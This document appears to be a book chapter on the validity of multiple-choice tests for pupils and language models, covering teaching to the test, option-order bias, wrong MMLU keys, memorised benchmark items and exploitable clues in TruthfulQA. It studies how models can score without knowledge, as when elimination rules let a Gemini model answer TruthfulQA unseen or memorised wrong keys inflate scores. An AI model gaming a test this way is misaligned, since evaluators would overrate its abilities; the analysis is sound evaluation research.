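In *The Real Test Bias* (1981), Frederiksen, a psychologist at ETS, argued that multiple-choice tests had nearly driven out tests that make students produce answers, because multiple-choice tests cost less. He also argued that schools would neglect whatever the surviving tests did not measure. He used "bias" to mean a bias against teaching certain skills, whereas people who accused tests of bias usually meant that they were unfair to some groups of test takers. He published the argument again in *American Psychologist* in 1984.

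The argument holds only if multiple choice misses something, and the high correlations between formats suggest that it often doesn't. Frederiksen accepted this for basic skills. Ward (1981), in *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests GREB*, tried verbal questions in four formats, three of which required people to produce the answer. The format did not change the pattern of correlations for sentence completion and antonyms.

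Frederiksen thought the format mattered for complex problems, especially ill-structured ones, which don't supply everything needed to solve them and may have several good answers. Suppose burglaries in a town fall by a third in the year after it installs new street lights, and a student has to suggest explanations. Burglars may avoid lit streets, but the police may also have changed how they record burglaries, or a gang may have moved away. If a test prints these explanations and asks the student to judge them, she no longer has to think of them.

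In *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test*, Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward (1978) gave 172 psychology students in their last year of college six problems that asked for written hypotheses and eight that a machine could score. Even after correction for unreliability, scores on the two versions did not correlate highly enough to count as measures of the same thing. The correlations were lowest for the number of hypotheses. Only the number students wrote themselves was related to divergent production, the ability to come up with many different ideas. The researchers concluded that the machine-scored version would add little to what the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) already measured, while the written version would add information about divergent production.

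The difference was narrower than that conclusion may suggest. In both versions, the quality of the hypotheses was related to reasoning, flexibility and knowledge of psychology, much as GRE scores were. The main thing the machine-scored version did not measure was how many ideas a student had, and people can disagree about whether that is part of scientific thinking. More anxious students also tended to write more hypotheses, so some of the information added by the written version may have been irrelevant.

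Test designers can make multiple-choice items a little more like ill-structured problems. *Ill-Structured Problems as Multiple-Choice Items* (Carlson, Ward and Woisetschlaeger, 1983) presents logical reasoning items that leave test takers to work out more of the necessary assumptions themselves. These items test some of the work of framing a problem, but test takers still don't have to produce an explanation.

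Frederiksen also suggested that conventional tests encourage schools to teach for crystallized intelligence (learned knowledge and skills) and discourage teaching that might develop fluid intelligence. This suggestion is harder to check than his prediction that schools would drop untested skills, and more speculative, since it assumes that schools can develop fluid intelligence by teaching differently.

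### What happens in the classroom

In *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?* (1991), Shepard reviewed observations and surveys of teachers in many American schools. In districts where test results had serious consequences, 68 percent of teachers said they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the school year. An 18-month observational study found that elementary teachers had replaced reading real books, writing and long projects with word recognition, arithmetic and spotting errors in spelling and punctuation. Elsewhere, teachers took time from social studies and science to teach the basic skills on the tests.

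The format also affected how teachers taught those basic skills. Children practised finding mistakes in other people's sentences instead of writing their own, and learned to guess by eliminating options. The distortion was greater where political pressure was stronger, and poorer districts spent more time on test preparation.

Test scores rose in this period, perhaps by more than learning did. A 1987 report by John Cannell drew attention to the claim that all 50 states were above the national average. This could be true, because test publishers compared pupils with a sample tested in an earlier year, and every state could have improved since. But in a 1990 follow-up, Linn, Graue and Sanders found that the gains states and districts reported were steeper than those on the National Assessment, a federal test whose questions are kept secret.

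Shepard and three colleagues then gave pupils in districts with high-stakes tests an unfamiliar test of the same content. According to preliminary results from one large district, pupils knew dramatically less reading and mathematics than their usual scores implied. She did not think that teachers were cheating, for the most part. In experiments, pupils who had practised one type of question often failed when the same skill came up in a slightly different form. A class that has spent months on

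24 + 38 = (A) 52 (B) 62 (C) 64 (D) 72

may do worse when the sum appears in a column with a blank line under it.

An unfamiliar test can also give scores that are too low. Pupils may lose marks because the layout confuses them, or try less hard because the result has no consequences for them. The drop in scores from the usual test to the unfamiliar one is therefore probably larger than the inflation in the usual scores. That inflation may also have causes other than the multiple-choice format. Shepard's review covered tests that combined multiple choice with basic skills and high stakes, and teachers under the same pressure would surely drill their pupils for an essay paper too.

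Defenders of testing dispute this whole line of criticism. In *Teaching to the test*, Phelps objects that it treats tests as poorly correlated with learning, and accuses people in education who dislike outside scrutiny of promoting it. *The Effect of Testing on Achievement* summarizes research from 1910 to 2010, including 177 quantitative studies. Its average estimates of the benefit of testing start at about 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group to about the 71st percentile. This large benefit doesn't contradict the classroom studies, because testing can improve the skills it covers while pupils write less and learn less science.

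AI developers face a similar temptation. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task defined precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The practice tasks may closely resemble the test even if developers keep the test items out of training. The comparison with schools is only partial, because drill leaves less lesson time for science or writing, whereas a developer can often add other kinds of training.

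### How many tasks a performance test needs

If teachers will teach to any important test, one solution is to build tests worth teaching to. In 1991 advisers to the National Education Goals Panel, which tracked progress toward goals for American schools, proposed such tests as national examinations. Pupils would carry out complex tasks, such as planning an experiment or analysing historical documents, and practising for the examination would be good instruction. Shepard called the vision inspired but thought nobody yet had the technical, curricular or political know-how to carry it out nationally.

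The main technical difficulty is that each task takes so long. A pupil may do well on an experiment with plants because she has a garden, and badly on one with batteries. To find out how good she is at experiments in general, the tester has to try her on several. If scores on any two tasks correlate r on average, the reliability of the total score on n tasks is

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

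The table shows how many tasks it takes to reach a reliability of 0.80 if each lasts half an hour.

| Average correlation between tasks | Tasks needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 hours |
| 0.3 | 10 | 5 hours |
| 0.2 | 16 | 8 hours |

If multiple-choice items correlated only 0.1 with each other, each would be a much poorer measure than any of these tasks. Thirty-six of them would still reach a reliability of 0.80, and would take 36 minutes at a minute each. They could also cover 36 topics, so the pupil's garden would help her with one or two at most.

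Actual written tests can fall well short of 0.80. By the same formula, the third-grade mathematics test in the Ohio study would have needed about seven times as many written items to reach 0.80, and a little over three times as many multiple-choice items.

A performance test with two or three tasks can therefore underrepresent the construct as badly as a multiple-choice test. It covers more of what a scientist does, but far less of the subject's content. Irrelevant factors, such as how well pupils write up their results, may also affect the scores. Teachers can drill pupils in a particular experiment until they can do it without understanding it, so performance scores can become inflated too.

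Frederiksen proposed using such tasks in teaching, where they would provide practice and feedback as well as scores. A teacher who sets ten experiments over a year then doesn't need an extra five hours for testing. This works well for a teacher who wants to know what to explain next, but less well for comparing schools, because pupils will have had different amounts of help. For comparing schools, it makes sense to use multiple choice to cover the subject and a few longer tasks to test skills it misses, as long as nobody puts much weight on a pupil's score on a single task.

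### Medical examinations and real patients

Frederiksen's concern applies directly to medicine. In *Development of Methods for Selection and Evaluation in Undergraduate Medical Education* (1981), Frederiksen, Ward and colleagues set out to measure how medical students solve diagnostic problems. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, and calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-made case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases.

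In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026, first version released April 2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what happens when the patient has to supply the facts. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common situations, such as a sudden headache or a cold, and agreed on the right course of action for each from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant to each scenario.

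The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could talk to a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

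| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose a course of action about as well as people who used one, and they were significantly better at naming a condition. Their odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times as high, which would raise a rate of 34 percent to about 48 percent.

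The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them the opening message was incomplete, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people who described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain got different advice from a model: one to seek emergency care, the other to lie down in a dark room.

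The second loss came when people decided which of the models' suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. People's final lists were shorter, but only 39 percent of the conditions on them were correct, hardly better than a random selection from the models' suggestions.

Removing the options from a medical examination would not have revealed either problem. People in the study chose a course of action from five options and named the conditions in their own words, and they did badly at both. The models did much better at naming conditions when they received the whole scenario at once, as they do in an examination.

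Bean and colleagues then checked whether scores on exam-style questions could have predicted the results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60 percent, roughly the human pass mark. Their MedQA scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for choosing a course of action. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

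The scores also barely predicted which combinations of model and scenario would go well. This is weaker evidence, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. The tinnitus scenario had six, so one answer changed the score by 17 percentage points. Chance errors of that size would hide any relationship that wasn't strong.

Replacing the people with another language model didn't solve the problem. Simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but their results for conditions were unrelated to those of real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients either all chose correctly or all chose wrongly, while real people varied much more. Simulations might improve if developers train them on real conversations, such as those *ChatBench* (2025) collected from people working through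 396 MMLU questions with a model.

### Later evidence

The models in Bean's study date from 2024, and the people were acting out a scenario. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied people with symptoms of their own. The researchers, all at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a system built on the company's Gemini model. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28 percent more accurate on average. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether they asked the standard questions from medical training or chose their own.

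The system was more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations. The comparison used 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a health care provider, and a list counted as correct if that diagnosis was among its first five entries. Better interviewing can therefore reduce the first loss in Bean's study. But Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not what people concluded from it, so their result doesn't show whether the second loss is any smaller.

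Users with medical training seem to gain more from a model's suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. But the students worked from prepared cases, so they didn't have to interview patients.

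The way researchers record a model's advice can also change the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies when it had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried other formats on other models. In one of their own test cases, about asthma, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

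On the 60 original cases, the effect was reversed. Six models were right 84.4 percent of the time when they answered a patient-style message with a letter, and 78.7 percent when they answered it freely. Part of that gap came from converting free answers to letters. In the emergency cases, every free answer scored as not urgent enough about going to hospital still recommended care the same day. Many answers also told the patient to go to an emergency department if some further sign was present, and in a conversation the patient could have said whether it was.

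The 51.6 percent figure also has the weakness of a performance test with few tasks, because it came from only four cases. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave their six models the basic version of each case in the original format, the models underestimated the urgency in 8 of 48 answers, all on the same asthma case.

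A trial in ordinary clinics can measure what happens to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Those with the model were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts judged 918 of 1,000 of the model's most urgent comments mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000.

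Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, but the researchers calculated that they would need more than 100,000 to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

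## Option order, wrong keys and memorised questions

An examination board can spread the correct answers evenly over the letters, have somebody check the answer key, and keep the paper secret until the day of the test. A mistake in any of these steps usually changes a candidate's result by a mark or two. Benchmark developers have less control. They often publish thousands of items online without anyone checking each one, and AI companies train models on text from the internet.

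### People look in the middle

People tend to put the correct answer in the middle when they write a single multiple-choice question, and tend to look for it there when they answer one. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that both groups preferred the middle positions to the ends by up to three or four to one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, the ends attract attention, so people avoid them when hiding something or looking for what someone else has hidden.

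The preference for middle options is much weaker in real examinations, where test makers even out how often each letter is correct. On a typical test with four options, about 55 percent of the wrong answers that test takers choose are in the two middle positions, compared with 50 percent if position made no difference. If blind guessers favoured the middle by the same amount, they would get 27.5 percent of items right when the key is B or C, and 22.5 percent when it is A or D. The higher chance of guessing a middle key helps weak test takers most, which fits Attali and Bar-Hillel's finding that items with a middle key are easier and separate strong from weak test takers less well.

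Item writers may cause some of this. If they put the most tempting distractor in the middle, test takers who answer wrongly will choose the middle more often, even if they ignore position. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (2023) called the earlier research inconclusive, perhaps because few researchers had run large experiments in real tests.

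Using each letter equally often for the correct answers also creates a clue. Suppose a student is sure of 20 answers on a 25-question test with five options per question, and only two of the 20 are D. If the test maker has used every letter about equally often, D is the best guess for the rest. In *Seek whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali found that the SAT's makers balanced the key in this way and that a test-wise student could gain as much as 16 points from it. Choosing the position of each correct answer at random would remove the clue.

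### Letters and positions in models

A language model's bias towards one option letter can make it miss a question it would otherwise get right. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model correctly chose A, heat. The researchers then rotated the options so that heat moved to B, C and D in turn. The model chose A every time, so its answers became electrical, solar and light. Heat still received between 32 and 44 percent of the probability, which suggests that the model partly recognised the correct answer but its bias towards A was stronger.

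This experiment can't show whether the model prefers the letter A or the first position, because A always labelled the first option. To tell these preferences apart, an evaluator has to move the letters as well. The table shows how this would affect two imaginary models.

| What the evaluator moves | Model that always picks the first option | Model that always picks the letter A |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only; letters stay in order | Answer changes | Answer changes |
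| Each answer together with its letter | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| Letters only; answers stay in place | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |

Counting how often a model picks each letter can be misleading about how much option order affects its accuracy. Suppose an evaluator rotates the options of 100 four-option items, and two models each choose A 31 percent of the time. The first model changes its answer on 40 items, and 40 percent of its choices on those items are A. On the other 60, it picks the same option wherever that option appears, so its choices fall evenly on the four letters, and A gets 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 31 percent. The second model changes its answer on only eight items but always picks A on them, which gives 0.92 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 1 = 31 percent. Rotating the options could change the first model's accuracy by up to 40 percentage points, but the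 second's by no more than eight.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. When the options were reordered, less accurate models changed their answers far more often, with a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of answers that changed. Changes were most common when the two leading options were nearly tied, so order seems to matter most when a model is unsure.

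The researchers compared two remedies on benchmarks with at least four options. One estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides its probabilities by that estimate. The other asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and combines the probabilities. Without a remedy, a model's accuracy could change by 16.7 points on average, depending on which letter held all the correct answers. The letter correction reduced this to 9.6 points and the reversal to 8.2.

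The order of the options decided which model scored higher in 15.4 percent of model pairs. The letter correction left that figure unchanged, while the reversal lowered it to 10.6 percent. The reversal also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it raised the share of items with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points.

### Reading the choice

Some evaluators take a model's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the next token. But a model tuned for conversation may be about to write "The answer is" first, and the most probable letter may then reflect a tendency to start with "A" more than the answer the model would eventually give. In 2024 Xinpeng Wang and colleagues showed that the most probable first letter often disagreed with the written answer.

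Reading the written answer avoids this, but someone has to write a program that extracts it. When models reasoned in writing, Ok and colleagues' program took the last explicit answer or, if there was none, the last standalone letter. Under such a rule, a reply that never states an answer and ends "so it can't be D" counts as a choice of D.

### From the early findings to current models

Researchers documented most order effects in 2023 and 2024. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) recounts that Chujie Zheng and colleagues found the option letters themselves were a main cause, and that Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 percent when they reordered the options. Norah Alzahrani and colleagues showed that reordering could change the ranking of models. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that every model tested lost accuracy.

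Such results can go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44 percent of the findings as expired and another 34 percent as weakened.

Order effects have shrunk too, though unevenly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. They repeated this with 1,425 questions in each of four other languages. The table shows the gap in percentage points between a model's accuracy at its best and worst letters. The step-by-step columns are for models told to reason before answering.

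| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Worst other language, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues concluded that larger models are much less affected. The table supports this only loosely. Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B on direct answers, and the gap for GPT-5.2 in Chinese is far too large to be chance. Reasoning helped more consistently than size did. DeepSeek-V3.2 became almost even across the letters when it reasoned at length before answering.

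Other tests suggest that the strongest models have little systematic preference for particular option positions in English. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options on the American law school admission test changed between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of leading models' answers. Small models changed 25 to 30 percent of their answers, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

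A model's accuracy can stay stable while many of its individual answers change. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave six general-purpose models 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions in eight different option orders. No model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points. Yet when they reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on 170 questions. Of these answers, 56 went from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right, and 52 from one wrong option to another.

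Many of these changes would have happened without any reordering. When GPT-6.1-sol saw the questions eight times in the original order, it chose the same option every time on 82 percent of them. Across the six models, reordering raised the share of questions with a changed choice by 2 to 7 percentage points over plain repetition. On a set of MMLU items, Ok and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol changed 1.7 percent of its answers when they repeated the question and 1.6 percent when they reordered the options. For this model, the variation is mostly chance error, which lowers reliability but doesn't favour any option position.

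A model can also give consistent results that partly depend on something irrelevant, as the haberdasher test did. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 is one of other developers' attempts to reproduce Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives. The reproduction chose the same option in all eight repetitions of every question. But when Song and colleagues reordered the options, it answered incorrectly at least once on 23.2 percent of the questions it had initially got right. They moved each label with its option, so a preference for particular labels can't explain the changes.

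Easy tests can't reveal much about order effects. If a model averages 98 percent over the four rotations of each item, it can change its answer on at most 8 percent of items, because each of those items must include at least one wrong answer. Questions without a correct answer have no such limit. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five options 22.1 percent of the time in scenarios about military escalation, compared with 20 percent for an even spread.

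Shuffling the options also doesn't remove clues in their wording. Ovcharov hid the questions of 400 legal items and moved each item's keyed answer to every position in turn. Average accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of that in the original order.

### Wrong answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint that used agreement among models to find MMLU questions with wrong keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option, and it differed from the key.

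The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and for the second, experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

One item covers what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer, that both fall, is wrong because GDP counts only what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumption and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so GDP stays the same, as all 12 models answered.

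The 63 wrong keys are 1.2 percent of the questions, but agreement among models misses many errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, corrected 85 keys in the set, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 (40 percent) of the original keys. Adding the 51 that they missed gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1 percent. If the same method finds 40 percent of all wrong keys, there are about 158, or 2.9 percent.

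*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the MMLU-Redux review, estimated a higher figure, with errors in 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions. In virology, reviewers found faults in more than 57 percent of the questions they checked, including wrong keys in 30 percent and unclear questions in 15 percent. The overall estimate isn't directly comparable with Yue and Vance's, because they looked for wrong keys and the review also counted other faults.

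An error rate limits the highest score that knowledge alone can earn. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, p the share of sound items that a model answers correctly, and m the share of wrong keys that it happens to match. Then

score = p(1 − e) + me.

A model that knows everything has p = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 2.1 percent of the keys are wrong, it scores 97.9 percent. If all of the 6.49 percent of items that are faulty had wrong keys, it would score 93.5 percent. But a well-informed test taker will sometimes match the key of an unclear question, and if that happened on half of the faulty items, the highest score would be 96.8 percent. A model that scores above the limit must be matching some wrong keys, and the extra points don't reflect more knowledge.

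### When agreement is good evidence

Yue and Vance's models were right in nearly every resolved dispute with the answer key, but the method won't work this well on every test. Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 20 wrong keys, and the models unanimously disagree with ten of them. If the models also all give the same wrong answer to one sound item, ten of the 11 disputes reveal a wrong key. On a harder test, they might do this on 50 sound items, and then only ten of the 60 disputes would reveal a wrong key.

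Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models all disagreed with the key on 8.9 percent of items in MMStar, a benchmark with images. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent by chance. The paper therefore called the disputed items only candidates for correction. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, the shared answer was wrong 13 to 22 percent of the time on three benchmarks and 79 percent on a harder one, although some of those keys may be wrong too.

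Results from other tests vary as much. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all missed 160 of the roughly 12,000 items in MMLU-Pro. On seven items, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option. Six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct answer, but most of the items that all the models missed were sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked three statistics examinations against models' answers and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice items in one, a high school test, and none in the other two.

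Human examinations, like benchmarks, contain wrong keys. But examiners have a good chance of noticing when their strongest candidates fail an item that weaker ones pass, and can then mark the papers again. Corrections to a benchmark help only if evaluators adopt them, and scores from before a correction are not comparable with scores from after it.

Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions from their three medical benchmarks. They chose 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models had answered wrongly, and 60 that all 12 had answered correctly. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, examined every flagged question, and 125 remained flagged. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking. Some of the 125 may not be faulty, because the auditors could share the tested models'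 mistakes.

Besides wrong answer keys, Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions and faults in grading, such as a program that rejects "4.00" when the answer is 4.

### Memorised items

Messick listed prior familiarity with the material as a source of construct-irrelevant easiness. A model's training data may contain a whole benchmark's questions, options and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. MMLU was exposed to this problem from the start because its items came from free online sources.

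How much memorised questions raise a model's score depends on how many it remembers and how many it could answer anyway. If it remembers the key to a share c of the items and answers the rest with accuracy p, its score is c + (1 − c)p. Remembering 20 percent of the keys would raise one model from 80 to 84 percent, but a weaker one from 50 to 60 percent. Memorisation can therefore make models look closer in ability than they are.

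Seeing an item in training doesn't always make the score misleading. A student who learns from a past paper that sugar dissolves faster in hot water has learned some chemistry. The score is misleading when the test-taker remembers only that the answer to question 12 is C, or can answer the familiar wording but not a different question about the same fact.

One way to detect memorisation is to ask for something that can't be worked out from knowledge of the subject, such as the exact wording of a hidden distractor. Ovcharov's models sometimes reproduced that wording, but they did no better on those items when the question was hidden. Signs of exposure therefore don't prove that exposure raised the score.

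Wrong keys provide another test for memorisation. A model that correctly applies the economics of imports should reject the keyed answer about the entertainment system, so a model that chooses it may have memorised the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* treats agreement with wrong keys as possible evidence of memorisation. However, some wrong keys are also common mistakes, which a model could make without having memorised the key. Yue and Vance's method relies on unanimous disagreement with the key, so it cannot detect a wrong key that one of the models has memorised. This may be one reason why it missed 51 known errors.

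Evaluators can also change the item. A model that has memorised the answer to "1/2 + 1/3" might fail if the question becomes "How much is a third added to a half?", or if the sum becomes 1/2 + 1/4 and 5/6 stays as a distractor. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) changed the length of the options, the type of problem and irrelevant nouns, and found that models from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o generalised poorly across these changes.

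The most drastic change is to remove the correct answer. Góral and Wiśnios (2024), in *When All Options Are Wrong*, found that models did much worse on such items, though Llama 3.1 405B often noticed that no option was correct. Kim and Jung more recently found a similar result, even on items that GPT-5-mini had consistently solved. But a model that has never seen an item may also choose the closest option because the prompt asks it to choose.

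A drop in accuracy after any such change could therefore come from memorisation or from the change itself. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to make the same change to new items that no model can have seen. If accuracy falls by 12 points on the old items and by 10 on the new ones, only about two points of the drop are evidence of memorisation.

A completely new test avoids the old wording, but its questions may be harder or cover newer facts. Some of the hardest items in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) concerned court rulings that were too recent for the models' training data. A low score on those items shows that a model's knowledge is out of date, which a lawyer would want to know, but it doesn't show whether the model memorised older tests. Once developers publish the new test, it can also enter the training data of later models.

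### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In the Colombian test, all 15 models answered the same 95 of the 305 multiple-choice items correctly and missed the same five, so only the other 205 items affected the ranking.

When scores are near the maximum, a few faulty items can matter more than real differences in knowledge. A test of 1,000 items might have 20 with wrong keys. If model A misses ten of the sound items, model B misses 20, and neither gives any of the wrongly keyed answers, they score 97.0 and 96.0 percent, although B makes twice as many real mistakes. If B has memorised 15 of the wrong keys, its score rises to 97.5 percent, above A's.

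Even without memorisation, A's lead would be uncertain. If A and B never miss the same sound item, A alone is right on 20 items and B alone on 10. Two equally able models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

Dropping the items that every model solves makes the differences look larger but adds no information about which model is better. It also increases the share of wrong keys. In the example, 20 of the 30 items that A misses have a wrong key, so a developer who built a harder test from A's failures would collect mostly items with wrong keys. In the medical audit, at least eight of the 12 models agreed on an answer other than the key in 94 of the 107 questions that all 12 had missed, and the auditors rejected the key in 59 of them.

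## Multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, dangerous knowledge and values

Errors in the answer key and memorised questions can put the wrong model at the top of a ranking. An invalid score can do more harm if a developer relies on it to decide whether a model is safe to release. Researchers have written multiple-choice tests of at least three attributes that matter for such decisions: whether a model tells the truth, whether it knows things that would help someone build a weapon, and what it values.

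### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. Models may learn to repeat these misconceptions from internet text, and a high score is supposed to mean that a model avoids them. The best model tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models generally did worst.

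The developers meant models to answer in their own words. To help with marking, they wrote several correct and incorrect reference answers to each question, many of them paraphrases of one another. They then reused these answers as options in a multiple-choice version, with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Their scoring compared how probable the model found each option, without showing it the options together. Other evaluators later began to show models all the options at once, and the paraphrases became clues. This invented item has the same fault:

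What happens to chewing gum after you swallow it?
(A) It leaves your body within a few days
(B) It stays in your stomach for seven years
(C) It stays in your stomach for years
(D) It remains in your stomach for seven years

B and D mean the same thing, which rules out both and leaves A and C. A also differs from the other three, which all say that the gum stays in the stomach.

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja estimated that a test-taker using these two rules could get 79.6 percent of the items right without seeing the question. The estimate assumes that the test-taker uses whichever rule leaves fewer options for each item, then guesses at random among those. When they had a Gemini model apply the rules, it got about two-thirds right.

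The benchmark's developers responded with a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Each question pairs the correct answer with one incorrect answer, so neither can be the odd one out. The developers chose the incorrect answers by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the correct ones in format and length.

They also argued that earlier scores were probably sound, because nearly all models did better with two options than with more. If the extra options had given useful clues, they reasoned, capable models should have done worse without them. But guessing scores 50 percent on average with two options and only 20 percent with five. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the answers and gets another 10 percent from the odd-one-out rule. With five options it scores 60 + 10 + 30/5 = 76 percent. With two options it can't use the rule,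 but it scores 60 + 40/2 = 80 percent. A model could therefore have exploited the clues and still done better on the two-option version.

The wording of the answers in the new version also gives clues to which are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of wording, such as the number of words and negations in an answer. It distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9 percent of the time without seeing the questions. Negation was the main clue. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Chandak and colleagues' options-only classifier, which could also use the meaning of the answers, reached 83 percent.

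This pattern arises partly because "no" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. But a model that denied every claim would look fairly truthful on such a test, even though it would also deny true claims, such as that octopuses have three hearts.

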